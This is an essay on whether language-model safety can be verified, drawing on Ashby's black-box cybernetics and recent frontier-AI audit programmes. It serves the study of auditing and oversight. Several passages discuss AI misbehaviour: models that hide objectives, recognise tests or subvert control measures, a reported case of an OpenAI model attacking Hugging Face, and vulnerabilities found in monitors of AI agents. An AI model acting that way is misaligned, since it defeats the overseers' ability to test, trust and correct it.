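# Ashby's claim that all real objects are black boxes, and whether the safety of language models can be verified

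## What a safety audit of a language model examines and claims

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A safety audit of one checks its developer's claims about its risks, such as the claim that it will not help someone build a weapon or that it does not work against the people who run it. In 1956, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that real objects "are in fact all Black Boxes", which an observer knows only by acting on them and seeing how they respond. If he was right that nobody ever knows a mechanism completely, what can an audit of a language model establish?

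Whether a language model's safety can be verified depends on what the auditor can examine, what exactly the audit claims, and how much certainty "verified" requires.

### Weights, activations and training

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It takes in text, cut into pieces called tokens (short words or parts of longer ones), and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

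The constants are the model's weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of them or more, and they stay the same from one user to the next. The activations are the numbers that the function produces on the way from input to output, and these change with every text. In the simplest kind of layer, a list of activations x comes in. The layer multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a further list of weights b, and applies a fixed rule σ, such as replacing every negative number with zero:

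h = σ(Wx + b)

The list h then goes into the next layer. A model stacks dozens of layers, and some of them also mix information between tokens.

Developers choose the data, the training targets and the shape of the network, but a training program sets the weights. The weights start at random values. The program feeds the model a huge amount of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds use other targets. In reinforcement learning, for example, the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, such as code that passes its tests.

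A developer who has all of a model's weights has a complete description of the function it computes, and can work out its output for any particular input. Nobody has such a description of most objects, but it still falls well short of understanding. The weights come with no labels showing which groups of them do a given job, such as recognising a request for medical advice. Safety questions are also mostly about inputs that nobody has tried. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of just 100 tokens, so a general statement about the model has to rest on something other than checking every case.

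### What an audit is, and what an auditor can see

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party of an organisation's records, technology and claims, to see whether they are accurate and whether the organisation meets the standards that apply to it. They say an audit can involve both verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which means measuring or characterising something.

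A safety audit usually has to examine more than one model, because a company runs many versions at once and the same weights can behave differently with different instructions, filters and tools. An auditor might correctly find that the company's main product is well controlled but never examine an internal research model with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from a correct finding about one part. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to treat it as expired when those conditions change, which can happen within days or weeks for an AI system.

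Auditors distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, as any customer can. With white-box access, the auditor has the weights and activations, and can record or alter the activations as the model runs, or train the model further and see what changes. Some arrangements fall between these two. For instance, an auditor with black-box access may also see the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, source code, training records, the company's own test results and conversations with staff. An auditor can have plenty of documents and no weights, or the reverse, so these kinds of access can't be ranked in a single order.

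The auditors use "black-box" more narrowly than Ashby did. They mean that the auditor's access to the model is restricted, and a company can lift that restriction. Ashby's Black Box is any system that someone studies through a chosen set of inputs and outputs, so a model can still be one after the auditor has received all its weights.

### Who has which access now

Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and white-box access was rare. Some developers gave outside evaluators more access than customers get. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had let some outside groups test early checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through development). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access to their most capable internal models,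 including raw chains of thought.

Another complaint, made in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that outside testers often saw only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the one that arose much earlier in development and led an OpenAI model to attack the company Hugging Face.

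On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would show the material to outsiders who could publish their conclusions. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic does not pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

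Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require cuts within narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, in Ukrainian). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up AI research inside the company. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so an outside reader has to trust METR's judgement as well as its data, and has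 little to check either against.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each gets access according to what its evaluation needs. The possible materials, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the company's announcement, include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. The jobs differ quite a lot:

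- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert the measures meant to keep them, or their successors, under control.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
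- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains. The question is how well those tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will analyse model internals. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

The pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but is glad that the programme exists and approves of the choice of assessors. One restriction Mowshowitz quotes is that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.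 If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

Of the four jobs, only Goodfire's centres on model internals, and it is the least like an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Most of the new access is outside-the-box access and earlier, better-equipped testing of behaviour. This is a real change from 2025, but it has not yet given the public much independent white-box evidence.

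### Three sample claims

The claims that auditors face tend to be broad. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or one of the company's weaker models, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using non-public material. Anthropic's claim contains no number, and it concerns the company's practices about as much as the model. Apollo's four questions at OpenAI are more specific, but the claim that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" still depends heavily on how "subversion" is defined.

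Three simpler claims make it easier to see what each kind of evidence can do.

**Claim A:** the model fails fewer than 1 in 10,000 times on a stated kind of task.

**Claim B:** the model has no hidden objective that it would act on in deployment.

**Claim C:** a stated mathematical function never exceeds a stated bound.

Claim A is about how often the model fails. Suppose the model summarises hospital notes, and a failure is a summary that leaves out an allergy. If D is the mix of notes the model will be given, the claim is that the probability of failure on a note drawn at random from D is below 0.0001. A single failure does not refute this. But the claim depends heavily on D, so if the hospital changes, or doctors start writing notes differently, the old figure no longer applies.

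Claim B is that the model has no hidden objective. An objective here is an outcome that the model steers towards across many situations, and it is hidden if the model's behaviour does not reveal it when developers look. The claim covers situations that have not happened yet, and a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. There is also no agreed way to measure whether a model has an objective, so part of the dispute over claim B is about what would make it true.

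Claim C has the form "for all x in a set X, f(x) ≤ c", so a single exception would make it false. As a simple example, let f(x) be the larger of 0 and 2x − 1, for x between 0 and 1. Then f(x) never exceeds 1, because 2x − 1 is at most 1 whenever x is at most 1. In practice the function might be a small neural network with known weights, and the proof would be far longer. In both cases the claim is about a mathematical object, and it is a further claim that some machine in a data centre computes that object.

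### Three senses of "fully verified"

People who disagree about whether anyone can fully verify a safety claim are often using the phrase differently.

"Verified" can mean proved from stated premises. The toy version of claim C can be proved this way in one line, and no later discovery about computers will invalidate the proof.

It can mean *beyond any possible doubt about the deployed system*. The one-line proof is not enough for this, because a chip might round a number wrongly, an engineer might have installed a different version of the software, or a user might find a way to enter x = 3. The proof holds only if none of this happens, and someone has to check that with instruments and records that could also be faulty.

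"Verified" can also mean *supported well enough to act on*, as it ordinarily does when an inspector passes a lift. How much support is enough depends on what happens if the claim is false, so the same evidence might justify releasing a homework helper but not a system that runs a power grid.

Brundage and colleagues use something close to this last sense. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. The first represents the best current practice, and they count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among its first examples. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Even the fourth is a standard for trusting a company's evidence. Claim B would remain difficult to establish if the company were entirely honest, because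 the company itself may not know whether the claim is true.

They also warn of the "expectations gap", a problem from financial auditing. The public tends to believe that a clean audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors see their job as more modest. A developer that calls its model "verified" invites the same misunderstanding.

People hold four main positions on how far an audit can go. The first is that behaviour is the only evidence anyone can ever have about a model, however much of its internals the auditor can inspect. The second is that reading a model's internals and experimenting on them gives evidence that behavioural tests alone would miss. The third is that some safety claims can be proved mathematically, given a precise enough statement of what the system must not do. The fourth is that assurance is a matter of degree, so the sensible aim is a safety case (a structured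 argument with evidence) that is strong enough for the use in question.

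## The view that behaviour is the only possible evidence

If Ashby was right that all real objects are Black Boxes, the parts inside a model are boxes too, and an auditor who opens it up knows each of them only by how it responds. Some later cyberneticists took this idea much further. Some philosophers of science have argued that people can have good reason to trust a system they can't see into, provided it is reliable. Together, these two lines of argument are the best case that safety assurance can't go beyond testing behaviour.

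### Glanville's boxes that never turn white

Cyberneticists call a box "white" once an observer has worked out what goes on inside it. The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville thought this never really happens. *Inside every white box there are two black boxes* (Glanville, 1982) defines whiteness as the state in which an observer *believes* that he knows what is going on inside. Even then, the observer and the box together remain a black box to everyone else. Someone reading METR's redacted study of Anthropic is in roughly the position of such an outsider.

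Glanville's other reason is that rules that fit the same results can make different predictions. In *Behind the Curtain*, Glanville (1997) imagines a box that turns 1 into 3, 3 into 5, and 5 into 7, and asks what it will turn 7 into. The obvious rule, x + 2, predicts 9, but x + 2 + (x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5) fits all three results equally well and predicts 57. An observer can keep a rule only until it fails. In *Darkening the Black Box*, Glanville therefore calls whitening "illusory" and says that an explanation should be tested for whether it is viable, not whether it is true.

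A more radical view lies behind this one, that we can neither assert nor deny that reality exists independently of observers. An auditor doesn't have to accept that, because the number puzzle works just as well for someone who thinks the box contains a real mechanism.

In *Pask at the Centre*, Glanville also discusses Ashby's 1958 remark that the investigator and the box act on each other. The investigator's notes are therefore a product of both. This matters a lot for language models, though it seems like a nuisance to methodical testers, because a model's answer depends partly on how the tester words the question.

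*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) offers a milder version of the idea that a box is white only for a particular observer. A system is opaque to someone who lacks the knowledge they need, and that knowledge varies from person to person. An engineer fixing a loan-assessment program has to know which internal variables to change, while an examiner has to know whether it breaks discrimination law. On this account, an auditor can understand a model well enough for one purpose but not for another, which is a much less pessimistic conclusion than Glanville's.

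### Von Foerster's machines and Nizami's criticism

Heinz von Foerster, another cyberneticist, distinguished two kinds of machine, which Nizami (2020), in *Glanville’s ‘Black Box’*, uses to make sense of Glanville. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. Von Foerster's example turns the letters A, U, S and T into 0, 1, 1 and 0, and once an observer has written down those four results there is nothing more to learn. A non-trivial machine also has an internal state, which affects the output and can change as the machine runs. For three of the letters, the simplest version works like this:

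| Input | Output in state I | Output in state II |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| U | 1 | 0 |
| S | 1, then switches to state II | 0, then switches to state I |

An observer who starts the machine in state I and tries A several times gets only 0s. Repeated U's give only 1s. Then S gives 1, and a second S gives 0. The sequence USA produces 111 or 000, depending on the machine's starting state. The machine is deterministic, but it looks erratic to anyone who can't see its state. The number of possible machines also grows quickly, from 256 with two inputs, two outputs and two states to 4,096 with a third input.

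In one respect a language model is a trivial machine. Its weights stay fixed, so the same text gives the same probabilities every time, apart from small rounding differences between computers. The software feeds the earlier part of a conversation back in as input, so it is not a hidden state. A product that remembers past conversations or uses outside tools does have other state. Even without such state, an observer cannot test the model on every possible text because there are too many.

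Nizami complains that Glanville changed his position without explaining why. In 1982, Glanville held that an outsider could bypass the first observer and probe the inner box directly. By 2009, he treated the observer and the box as a single sealed unit. Nizami suggests that Glanville started with trivial machines, which an observer can fully work out, and later switched to non-trivial ones, which change when someone probes them.

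Nizami then points out that a non-trivial machine consists of trivial ones connected together. In the example, one fixed table gives the output and another gives the next state. So a Black Box may have white boxes at its core. Nizami is interested in minds and doesn't suggest that anyone can extract them. But when the machine is on a workbench, an observer who can read its state predicts the next output at the first attempt, which is a serious problem for the view that looking inside adds nothing.

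Edward Moore studied such machines in 1956 and barred the experimenter from opening them, but Nizami quotes him calling this "a somewhat artificial restriction". *Enigmatic mechanisms in defense of the capability to have new ideas* (Fischer, 2013) shows that von Foerster's machine has the same structure as Enigma, the German cipher machine. Anyone who knew Enigma's wiring and rotor settings could predict every letter, although the machine baffled people who saw only its output.

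### Trusting what nobody can see into

The practical case for judging a system by its behaviour does not depend on this philosophy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once asked people to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. In *All Boxes Are Black*, Adam Elkus (2020) quotes this along with a reply from Peter Wang, the head of a software company. Wang said that medicine already works this way, because anyone who takes a pill is trading off a likely cure against likely complications.

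Given those two cure rates, choosing the human is hard to justify. But Hinton assumes the rates are known, and most of an auditor's work is finding out whether such a rate will hold for the next patient. His question also leaves out claim B, that a model has no hidden objective, and an AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate could still have one.

The most developed defence of trusting opaque systems is computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, proposed it for computer simulations, which go through far more steps than any person could check. If believing a result required someone to survey every step, nobody could ever have good reason to believe one. Durán and Formanek say that it is enough if a reliable process produced the result, meaning a process that gives correct results most of the time. They list four grounds for calling a simulation reliable:

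- verification and validation, which means checking that the program does its sums correctly and that its results fit the world
- robustness analysis, or seeing whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge

Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the idea to medical AI in 2021. In a passage that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes, they say that transparency at best contributes to trust, and that seeing it as the solution to opacity would be a mistake.

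*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 ID photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. The network was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had found some real pattern in the original photographs. Someone could trace which facial measurements led to each verdict and still have no reason to think faces reveal criminality. Durán considers it circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it.

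This is right about outputs that concern the outside world. It doesn't apply to claim B, which is about the model itself, because examining a network's computation is not a circular way to find out what it computes.

The example is just as awkward for anyone who wants to rely on test scores, because 95% is an excellent score. Durán accepts this and says reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He also wants to know whether the program implements sound scientific concepts and whether other researchers have tested and debated its results. An auditor can't find that out from outputs alone. Computational reliabilism doesn't require anyone to follow every step of a computation, but it does require much of what auditors call outside-the-box access.

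Paul Humphreys, the philosopher whose work on opacity started this debate, objected that one terrible error can ruin a system's claim to reliability while hardly changing its success rate. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* discusses the rocket Ariane 5, which failed about 37 seconds after launch because its software could not fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space. Engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it had always worked.

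Durán answers that reliability holds only under stated conditions, and that a disaster like this means some ground for trusting the system was inadequate, incorrect or missing. That seems fair, but the missing ground is much easier to identify after the rocket has blown up. He also notes that formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, would have caught the fault beforehand, but someone would have had to examine the code to do it.

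A more recent defence is more convincing because it is narrower. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers should trust opaque machine learning to turn radio data into pictures of black holes only where other methods provide independent checks, and that in those cases there is little need to make the system interpretable. Claim A, about how often a model leaves an allergy out of a summary, meets this condition, since a doctor can compare the summary with the notes. If auditors may look only at the model's output, it is much harder to say what could serve as an independent check on a hidden objective.

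### The argument for a ceiling, and where it fails

None of these authors puts forward the whole argument that audits can only ever test behaviour, and some of them would reject it. Their points do fit together into one, though:

1. Everything anyone learns about an object comes from acting on it or watching it, and noting what happens.
2. Reading a model's activations is no exception. The auditor feeds in a text and notes how part of the model responds.
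3. So internal evidence is also evidence of behaviour. Like any such evidence, it fits many possible mechanisms and cannot guarantee what happens next.
4. People reasonably trust surgeons, medicines and each other on the strength of how they behave.
5. Therefore an audit can do no better than test the model's text output, and doesn't need to.

The first three steps look sound to anyone who accepts Ashby's picture, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the meaning of "behaviour" changes. The word first covers the response of anything, including a single layer of a network, but in the conclusion it covers only the text that the model writes. If every part of a model has behaviour, an auditor with white-box access has more behaviour to observe. A blood test likewise reveals only how blood behaves, but doctors still have reason to order one.

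The extra observations can make a large difference. A machine could take von Foerster's four letters and act as a trivial machine until it receives one particular run of 40 letters, after which it reverses all its answers. There are 4⁴⁰ possible runs of that length, or about 10²⁴. A tester who fed in a million random letters a second would need about 38 billion years, on average, to trigger the reversal. The machine's complete table has only 164 rows, one for each combination of its 41 states and four inputs, and someone who had the table could find the run in an afternoon. Nobody can read a language model's weights like that, but that is because of current methods and the size of the models, and doesn't follow from anything in Ashby or Glanville.

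Glanville's claim that past regularity never guarantees future regularity doesn't help the argument either, because it applies as much to a model that has passed 10,000 tests as to internal measurements. Anyone who uses it to dismiss internal measurements has to dismiss behavioural tests as well, which leaves no behavioural assurance to serve as the upper limit.

The best reply is that internal evidence depends on behaviour for its meaning. Researchers can label a pattern of activations "deception" only because it appeared when the model was visibly deceiving someone, so behaviour remains the final test. This is a good reason to distrust a label that researchers have checked on only a few examples. But doctors also learned what blood results meant by testing people who were obviously ill, and they now use those results to find disease in people who feel fine. Researchers could likewise use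 a pattern learned from visible deception to detect deception that doesn't show in behaviour.

Defenders can also say that only outputs hurt anyone, so a model's internals hardly matter for safety if its outputs would be harmless in every situation it will ever encounter. That is true, but auditors observe only a sample of those situations, and the dispute is about what could justify a conclusion about the rest.

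### Why trust in people and medicines works

The fourth step, about surgeons and medicines, is more convincing than the conclusion. People do rely on things they don't understand, usually with good results. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but pharmacologists didn't work out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. This raises the question of what that trust was based on.

Much of our confidence in predicting people from their past behaviour comes from our shared nature. A hospital's managers can hire a surgeon without scanning her brain because they know a great deal about human beings, including that someone who has done 500 careful operations is very unlikely to have a secret rule to act differently on the 501st. The grounds for this kind of inference are much weaker with language models. They write like people because developers trained them to predict what people write, so their writing is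 poor evidence that they have human motives.

Medicines have no motives, and people trust them mainly because of trials. In a trial, researchers fix the dose and compare a defined group of patients who get the drug with others who don't. The result applies to later patients because their bodies work in much the same way. It can fail to apply, as it did with thalidomide, which doctors in the late 1950s thought of as a safe sedative. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers took it while pregnant.

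Developers can run trials on language models too, and in some ways more easily. They can give the same model the same case a thousand times, and every copy has identical weights, so they don't have to account for differences like those between patients. But unlike a drug, a model can sometimes detect whether it is in a trial or in ordinary use. A company may also replace its model within months, whereas a drug keeps the same formula for decades.

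Speed also matters. A surgeon operates on one patient at a time, so a bad surgeon harms a limited number of people before colleagues notice. A company can give a new model to millions of people in a day, and any fault reaches all of them at once. But the company can also record every conversation and withdraw the model just as quickly, whereas nobody can withdraw a tablet that a patient has already swallowed.

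A surgeon is also accountable for her work, because she can lose her licence, and knowing this gives her a reason to take care even when nobody is watching. Courts and regulators can penalise an AI company, but it is an open question whether the prospect of punishment affects what its model does when unobserved. Claim B raises a similar question. Elkus, who thinks that any opening of a black box is "local and ephemeral", concludes that people should spend less effort on the mystery inside machines and more on the responsibilities of those who choose their data and decide where to use them. This is a good argument for auditing companies, which requires documents and interviews as well as the model's answers.

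## The view that reading a model's internals adds evidence

In S.6/21 (chapter 6, section 21) of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a few pages after claiming that all real objects are Black Boxes, Ashby (1956) describes two people who study the same box and disagree about it because one can see a part that the other can't. The example shows what an observer gains by seeing more of a machine, and it supports the view that an auditor should look inside.

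### Ashby's two observers

The box has an input, I, and two parts, A and Z. Both parts respond to I, and Z also affects A. The observers want to know when A will show a certain behaviour, B. It does so only when the input is at α while Z is in state y, and Z is in state y only if the input was at µ one step earlier. A short run might go like this:

| Step | Input | State of Z | Does A show B? |
|---|---|---|---|
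| 1 | α | not y | no |
| 2 | µ | not y | no |
| 3 | α | y | yes |
| 4 | α | not y | no |
| 5 | µ | not y | no |
| 6 | β | y | no |
| 7 | α | not y | no |

Observer One sees the whole table and can predict B from the present state of the box, because B appears when α and y coincide. Observer Two can't see the third column, Z. Two sees B appear once in the four times the input is at α, so the box looks unreliable. But Two can look further back and notice that B appears when α comes straight after µ. Two then says that the box has a memory, which One has no need to assume. Ashby doesn't take sides, because the observers are talking about different systems, and only One's includes Z. He regards Two's appeal to memory as a substitute for observing Z.

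Two's predictions end up as good as One's, so someone who thinks behaviour is enough could also cite this example as support. But Two's task was easy because the decisive event was only one step back and had come up before. Ashby says the same reasoning applies if the event happened many steps earlier. Two would then have far more histories to sort through, while One would still have a single dial to check.

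An auditor who sees only a language model's text is in Two's position, with the text so far as the history of inputs and the activations as Z. Suppose a model writes insecure code if the user mentioned working for a particular bank 40 messages earlier. The text contains everything needed to predict this, because the activations depend only on the text and the fixed weights, but the auditor has to work out which of several thousand words triggered it. An auditor with white-box access might find an activation in a middle layer that is high just before the insecure code and low otherwise, and could monitor it without learning about the bank.

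Watching doesn't help if no test mentions the bank, because Z then never enters state y and One sees nothing unusual either. One would have to study the rule by which Z affects A, or set Z to y by hand. Researchers set a model's internal state by hand with activation patching, in which they copy activations from the model's run on one text into its run on another and see whether the output changes. This lets them test how the model behaves in a given state before they have found a text that leads to it. There may be no such text, so they still need to investigate any failure they find this way.

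### A new dial makes a new box

In S.6/3, Ashby says that all the knowledge obtainable from a Black Box "of given input and output" comes from recoding its protocol, the time-ordered record of its input and output states. This limit applies only to the given inputs and outputs, so an observer who can choose different ones can learn more. S.6/5 describes a chemist who can't predict how a system will behave until he takes traces of chloride into account. Ashby treats the enlarged system as a new Box, and says that a great deal of research consists of looking for a suitable set of variables.

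In a text-only audit, each line of the protocol contains an input text and an output text. White-box access adds the activations. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations after each, this is 655,360 more numbers per token. An auditor can ignore these numbers to get back the shorter protocol, but can't work them out from the text alone. So the longer protocol supports every conclusion that the shorter one does, and possibly others.

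Another of Ashby's examples shows how much the extra columns can matter. In S.6/8, he compares a heavy wheel driven through a spring with an electrical circuit that has matching properties. The two machines are "indistinguishable throughout an infinite number of tests" when their central parts are covered, but anyone could tell them apart at a glance with the covers off. Two language models could likewise give the same replies to every test, one because it has no hidden objective and the other because it recognises tests.

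The limit then applies again to the new box, because its longer protocol still fits more than one mechanism. For most objects this never ends. Ashby says in S.6/17 that a bicycle seems completely open to view, but that the ultimate links between pedal and wheel are forces between atoms, which nobody sees. A language model, considered as a mathematical function, is unusual because it has a bottom level of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, and an auditor with the weights can read every one of them.

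### States that an auditor can bring back

The experimenters Ashby describes also had trouble repeating their experiments. In S.6/6, he calls a state "inaccessible" if no input can restore it. One example is a new type of enemy mine that explodes during the investigation. A more ordinary example is an animal that learns, because it can't return to being untrained. Psychologists use another animal of the same species instead, which works if they want to learn about the species.

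Von Foerster's non-trivial machine was hard to study because every probe could alter it. This problem largely disappears with a language model, because an auditor can save the weights and activations at any moment, restore them exactly, and rerun the model from there a thousand times, changing one number each time. Someone with only black-box access can do part of this by sending the same text again, as long as the company hasn't changed the model.

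States can still be inaccessible for practical reasons. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Restoring a model that has broken into another company's computers also does not return the outside world to its earlier state.

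### Techniques that need more than text

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, made the case for deeper access when outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on black-box access. They set out which techniques each kind of access allows:

| Access | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Standard test sets; attacks written by hand; automated trial and error; attacks developed on another model and tried on this one |
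| Grey-box (limited internal information, such as token probabilities) | All of the above, plus searches guided by that information |
| White-box | All of the above, plus attacks guided by gradients, attacks on the activations, interpretability and further training |
| Outside-the-box | Checks of training data, methods and source code; tests designed around the developer's own findings |

A gradient shows how a small change to each input number would change the output, so a program can use it to search for inputs that make the model fail. Without the weights, a tester can estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time, which takes 1,001 queries for an input of 1,000 numbers. With the weights, the tester can compute the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the model. Casper and colleagues therefore see many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box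 ones.

The advantage is smaller for language models, because text is made of whole tokens that can't be changed slightly. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, including attacks written by hand. Activations, however, can change by any amount. Attacking them directly, which is like setting Z by hand in Ashby's box, can expose failures that are hard to reach through text.

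Further training can also help an auditor test what a model is able to do. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains, and researchers have almost entirely undone such training with a small number of harmful examples. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon can therefore train it to answer and check how good the answers are. If the model still can't do the task, that is much better evidence of inability than a refusal.

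Casper and colleagues also discuss sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers differently when users say they are conservative or liberal. With black-box tests, the auditor can only compare the model's answers on examples. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a classifier on them to tell the two kinds of user apart. If the classifier can't do so, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat them differently.

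The logic is sound in the extreme case where all the activations at some layer are identical for both users, because the later layers have no other input and must give the same output. In practice, a classifier might fail because it is a bad classifier, even if the activations do contain the information. A capable model will probably represent what its users tell it about their politics, so the classifier would succeed, and the auditor would still have to find out whether the model uses the information.

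Casper and colleagues say that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without additional assumptions. That is true, but for claim A, about how often a model leaves out an allergy, it may be reasonable to assume that the test cases resemble the ones the hospital will send. A thorough understanding of a model's computations could provide evidence that a failure doesn't exist at all, but Casper and colleagues describe achieving this at scale as an open challenge.

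Google had argued the opposite while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim is more plausible for source code than for weights, because a language model's source code reveals little about what the model has learned.

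Outsiders have gained more access since then, but mostly to the systems around the model. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of an AI developer.

### The audit gap and what laws demand

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu, two employees of the company Lexsi Labs, argued in the position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that new laws presuppose checks that outside auditors can't perform. They list 21 governance instruments, including statutes, voluntary codes and one vetoed bill. For each, they compare the access assumed by the evidence it accepts with the access that independent evaluators routinely have. They call the difference the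 "audit gap".

Three of the 21 are rated red, which means evaluators generally lack the access they need. Sixteen are amber, which means special arrangements could provide that access. One, a United Nations resolution, has no rating. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, is the only one rated even partly green, because it mostly covers things that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness.

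These ratings are less reliable than they look, because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text and rated some laws on claims they think the law implies. By their account, California's SB-53 explicitly requires developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. They infer that a meaningful risk-assessment report would have to establish things like the absence of hidden objectives, and they rate the law red on that basis. They concede that many regulators deliberately ask for a documented process because absolute verification is unattainable.

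Laws that call for outside auditors can be modest too. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Auditors can do much of that work with documents and interviews, and a company could pass with a model that nobody understands. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models. Still, "demands" is too strong a word for the provisions of most of these instruments.

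Seth and Sankarapu's other argument doesn't depend on the legal survey. They divide safety claims by the evidence that each one needs:

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or robustness to specified inputs | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain ability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
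| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

Their reason for the last two rows is that a model that hides a property during tests can leave the same record as a model that never had it. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a probability, makes this precise:

odds after testing = odds before testing × P(clean record if there is a hidden objective) / P(clean record if there is none)

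If a model conceals a hidden objective perfectly, it is certain to pass every behavioral test, as is a model without one, so the odds that it has one stay the same however many tests it passes. Suppose a detector that reads activations flags 90% of models with a hidden objective and 5% of models without one. If an auditor initially puts the probability of a hidden objective at 10% and the detector doesn't flag the model, the auditor multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.95, and the probability falls to about 1.2%. These figures are invented, and real ones would have to come from models whose objectives researchers already know.

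The argument is much weaker for a model that conceals imperfectly. If it gives itself away once in 1,000 tests on average, its chance of passing 10,000 tests undetected is less than 1 in 20,000. "Insufficient" is therefore fair for skilled concealment but too strong for clumsy concealment. Skill may depend mainly on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research lists this ability among the reasons why testing only the final version of a model isn't enough.

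The table also has no row for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, although Seth and Sankarapu say governments now want evidence of this. The further training that Casper and colleagues describe seems the obvious way to test such a claim, and it requires more than black-box access.

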